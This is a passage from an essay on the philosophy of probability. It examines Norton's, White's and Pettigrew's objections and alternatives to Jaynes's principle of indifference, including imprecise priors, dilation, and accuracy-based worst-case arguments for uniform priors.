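Norton's complaint that both observers know how minutes and seconds are related also depends on whether there is one person or two. A single person with a proper prior can't ignore this knowledge. Suppose Ben wants to know how long a process lasts, which is t minutes or 60t seconds. He can't give both numbers the same distribution because, as with doubling, no probability distribution over the positive numbers stays the same when we multiply them all by 60. Only an improper prior, such as 1/t, can treat the two numbers alike.

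A defender of Jaynes can use an example in which the observers don't know about each other. Suppose two translators are reading different versions of a chronicle, each unaware of the other version, and each version gives the length of a siege in a unit that nobody can now identify. The translators seem to have the same information, even though we may know the ratio of the units. But to conclude that they must use the same prior, we have to assume that two people with the same information must assign the same probabilities, which subjectivists reject. Scientists also rarely know so little about their units. A physicist who measures in seconds, for example, knows roughly how long a second is.

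### One degree of belief for everything uncertain

Jaynes and Savage agreed that a person's beliefs should form a probability distribution. Norton denied this for complete ignorance. In his code-book example, he held that exchanging every message with its negation should leave our beliefs unchanged. Land and sea may each be present or absent, so there are 16 logically distinct messages. One is certainly true and one is certainly false, and we must believe each of the other 14 exactly as strongly as its negation.

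He adds only that a statement can't have less support than another statement that implies it. Writing ≤ for "has no more support than", we get

sea without land ≤ sea = not sea ≤ not (sea without land) = sea without land.

The first inequality holds because "sea without land" implies "sea". The second holds because if there is no sea, there can't be sea without land. The two equalities come from exchanging each message with its negation. Since the chain ends where it began, every message in it has the same support. Similar reasoning covers the other messages, so all 14 get the same degree of belief, which Norton calls I.

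Probabilities can't work like this. "Sea" is true either with land or without it, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. If "sea" and the two cases were all equally probable, each would have probability zero. But "sea" must also be as probable as "not sea", which makes its probability 1/2.

Norton reaches the same state from Keynes's example of a man who lives in France, Ireland or Great Britain. If we are equally ignorant about all three, and remain equally ignorant after merging Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, then our degree of belief that he lives in France equals our degree of belief in Ireland and also in the British Isles. We therefore believe he lives in the British Isles no more strongly than we believe he lives in Ireland. The paradox disappears because degrees of belief no longer have to add like probabilities. The conflicts between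 symmetries disappear too, since every uncertain statement has the same degree of belief before and after any exchange.

Using I has a serious drawback. Bayes' theorem multiplies and divides probabilities, so it can't be applied to I, which isn't a number. If someone begins at I about whether a coin favors heads and then sees 20 heads in a row, she needs some other rule for revising her belief.

Betting is no easier for her. Suppose she values a ticket on any uncertain statement at the same price, c. She buys one ticket on "sea with land" and one on "sea without land", and sells one on "sea". The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses c. Norton can refuse to translate I into a price, because his degrees are only for comparing support. But then she can't use I to decide which bets to take. He argues that this state is useful for reasoning about certain indeterministic physical systems,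 but that doesn't help someone who has to decide under ignorance.

The philosopher Roger White draws the opposite lesson from the same structure. Gallow (2023), in *Indifference to anti humean chances*, groups White with Keynes as a defender of a modest principle, under which we should give equal credence (degree of belief) to propositions that the evidence treats symmetrically. This principle doesn't include the further claim that all possibilities are symmetric when we have no evidence.

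White argues that the paradoxes arise before we assign any probabilities. Suppose a square has a side of up to 2 feet, and therefore an area of up to 4 square feet. Suppose also that the evidence supports a side below 1 foot and a side above 1 foot equally, and supports areas of 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 square feet equally. A side below 1 foot is equivalent to an area below 1 square foot, and a side above 1 foot to an area of 1 to 4 square feet. So the evidence supports an area of 1 to 2 square feet as much as an area of 1 to 4. White finds this absurd and concludes that one of the judgments of symmetry was false, whereas Norton accepts it as characteristic of ignorance.

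White seems to be right about someone who has to act. A ticket on the wider range pays whenever a ticket on the narrower one does, and it also pays if the area is between 2 and 4. Unless she has ruled those areas out, she has a reason to prefer it. But White's argument shows only that one of the judgments is false, not which one.

### A range of priors

We can keep the addition rule for probabilities and still avoid choosing one prior by representing ignorance with a set of priors. Pettigrew quotes an example from Adam Elga that makes this approach attractive. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. If you are asked how strongly you should believe that the next object will be toothpaste, a range such as 0.1 to 0.8 may seem more honest than any single number.

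If the set contains every prior, the probability of each uncertain statement ranges from 0 to 1 across the set. "Sea", "not sea" and "sea without land" are then treated alike, as Norton wants, although each prior still follows the addition rule. Norton still objects that swapping statements with their negations turns the priors in the set into assignments that are no longer probabilities. For example, a prior that gives each face of a die 1/6 would instead give each face 5/6, for a total of 5.

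The bigger problem is that someone with such a set of priors can't learn. Philosophers call this inertia. Evidence multiplies the odds by the same number under every prior in the set, as it did for everyone in Jaynes's confused population. If that number is 1,000, a probability of 1/2 rises to 0.999, but a probability of one in a million rises only to about one in a thousand. If the set includes every probability strictly between 0 and 1, the updated set does too, however strong the evidence.

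Evidence does change a narrower set of priors. If the prior probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9 and the evidence multiplies the odds by 81, the posterior probabilities range from 0.9 to 0.9986. But we then need a reason for choosing 0.1 and 0.9 as the limits, and ignorance doesn't give us one.

White objects to ranges because they can also widen when we learn something, which is called dilation. Suppose you have no idea whether some statement is true, and your range for it is 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin, covers both sides, and writes "true" on one and "false" on the other, with the correct word on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin, and you see "true". The coin landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your beliefs about the two must now match. Either the statement gets a sharp 1/2, or your probability for heads spreads from 1/2 to the whole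 range from 0 to 1. White finds it incredible that a glance at a fair coin should do this, and recommends starting with the sharp 1/2.

However, the coin's fairness doesn't keep your probability for heads at 1/2 after you have seen the word. If the statement is that a die landed on six, with probability 1/6, seeing "true" should lower your probability for heads to 1/6, and seeing "false" should raise it to 5/6. So it isn't absurd for your belief about heads to depend on your belief about the statement. It is still odd that with a range from 0 to 1 you would end up in the same state whichever word you saw. You can predict before looking that you will give up 1/2, whereas with the die the two possible changes balance.

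White's sharp 1/2 avoids this only if the statement and its negation are symmetric, and it is hard to see why "the next object is toothpaste" and its negation would be. In 2019, Benjamin Eva proposed a different version of the principle, in which someone without evidence suspends judgment about which of two possibilities is more probable, without judging them equally probable.

### Keeping the worst error small

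Pettigrew once argued for equal probabilities from the aim of having accurate beliefs, without appealing to relabelling. A belief is more accurate the closer its probability is to 1 if it is true, or to 0 if it is false. *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (Pettigrew 2022) lists the Brier score among the standard measures. This score squares each possibility's distance from 1 or 0 and adds the results, so a higher score means less accurate beliefs.

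If Clara gives heads a probability of x and tails 1 − x, her score is 2(1 − x)² if the coin lands heads and 2x² if it lands tails.

| Probability of heads | Score if heads | Score if tails | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Moving x away from 1/2 in either direction makes one of the scores worse, so the worst score is smallest at 1/2. Pettigrew proves the same result for the uniform distribution over any finite list of possibilities. The uniform distribution has the same score whichever possibility is true. On the measures he allows, expected accuracy calculated with any probability distribution is higher for that distribution than for any rival. If a rival were at least as accurate as the uniform distribution in every case, its expected accuracy calculated with the uniform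 distribution would be at least as high, contradicting this property. So every rival does worse in at least one case, which makes its worst score worse than the uniform distribution's.

The proof works only if the measure of error treats the possibilities alike. If missing one outcome counted as a worse error than missing another, the safest prior would give more probability to the outcome that was worse to miss.

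The safest probability also depends on how we list the possibilities. For Pettigrew's godson, the safest probability that Joe wins is 1/3 if the list is Joe, Donald and Jo, and 1/2 if the list is "Joe wins" and "Joe loses". On the longer list, giving Joe 1/2 and the others 1/4 each has a worst score of 0.875, compared with 0.667 for equal thirds. On the shorter list, giving Joe 1/2 has a worst score of 0.5, compared with 0.889 for giving him 1/3. In 2016 Pettigrew argued that the boy should use the finest list his concepts allow. The answer then depends on his vocabulary, much as Keynes's condition depended on what we count as a country.

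Pettigrew has since rejected his own argument because he no longer thinks that rationality requires such caution. He follows the philosopher William James, who described believing truths and avoiding errors as competing aims and allowed people to weigh them differently. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) had discussed the argument's reliance on the worst case before Pettigrew rejected it.

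One way to do this is to give the best case a weight of λ and the worst case 1 − λ. With n possibilities, the uniform distribution is still best if λ is at most 1/n. If λ is larger, the best priors give one possibility a probability of λ and divide the rest equally. For a die and λ = 1/2, they give 1/2 to one face and 1/10 to each of the others, as Clara did. There are six such priors, one for each face. The rule ranks them equally, so someone who follows it has to choose one and give that face a higher probability than the others.

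Caution can also prevent learning, as Keynes's condition did. Pettigrew describes an urn that holds either one green ball and three purple ones, or three green and one purple. Someone will draw a ball, put it back and draw again, so there are eight combinations of contents and draws. The safest prior gives each a probability of 1/8. If the first ball is green, this prior still gives 1/2 to each of the two possible contents and 1/2 to green on the second draw. A person who started with equal probabilities for the two contents and used the known proportions would lower the probability of the mostly purple urn to 1/4 and raise that of a second green ball to 5/8.

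Wayne Myrvold raised this problem against Pettigrew's argument. His *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) concludes that if learning from experience should be possible, we have grounds to reject extreme caution. Pettigrew replies that we can recommend priors that respect the known proportions, but he accepts that someone who never learns from the urn may still be rational.

Jaynes's method doesn't lead to this prior. Swapping green and purple in both the urn and the draws leaves our knowledge unchanged, so the urn's two possible contents must be equally probable. Swapping the colors of the draws alone would change what we know about how the draws depend on the urn. The accuracy argument leaves out this knowledge when applied to a bare list of eight cases, so it can require equal probabilities where invariance does not.

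In *Justifying the principle of indifference*, Williamson (2018) offers another worst-case argument, which we can read in terms of either expected inaccuracy or expected loss. He prefers the loss reading because the inaccuracy reading conflicts with evidentialism, the view that what we should believe depends only on our evidence. On the loss reading, equal probabilities protect us against bad losses. That may be a good reason for Clara to act as if heads had a probability of 1/2, but it differs from Jaynes's reason, which concerned only what she knew.

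### Using a prior without believing it

Many statisticians use invariant priors without saying that anyone ought to believe them. *The Bayesian Way* presents indifference as a classical justification for default priors, which are meant to allow general-purpose inference, not to report anyone's opinion. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) says that no probability distribution can describe ignorance, and credits Jeffreys with looking for default priors with other justifications. One such justification is that posteriors from his priors behave very well in large samples.

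A default of this kind doesn't conflict with Savage's view, because a scientist can report what follows from it alongside what follows from her own prior. But it doesn't give Jaynes what he wanted. According to *Possibilistic inferential models*, statisticians still don't agree on which default priors are right, or whether any are.
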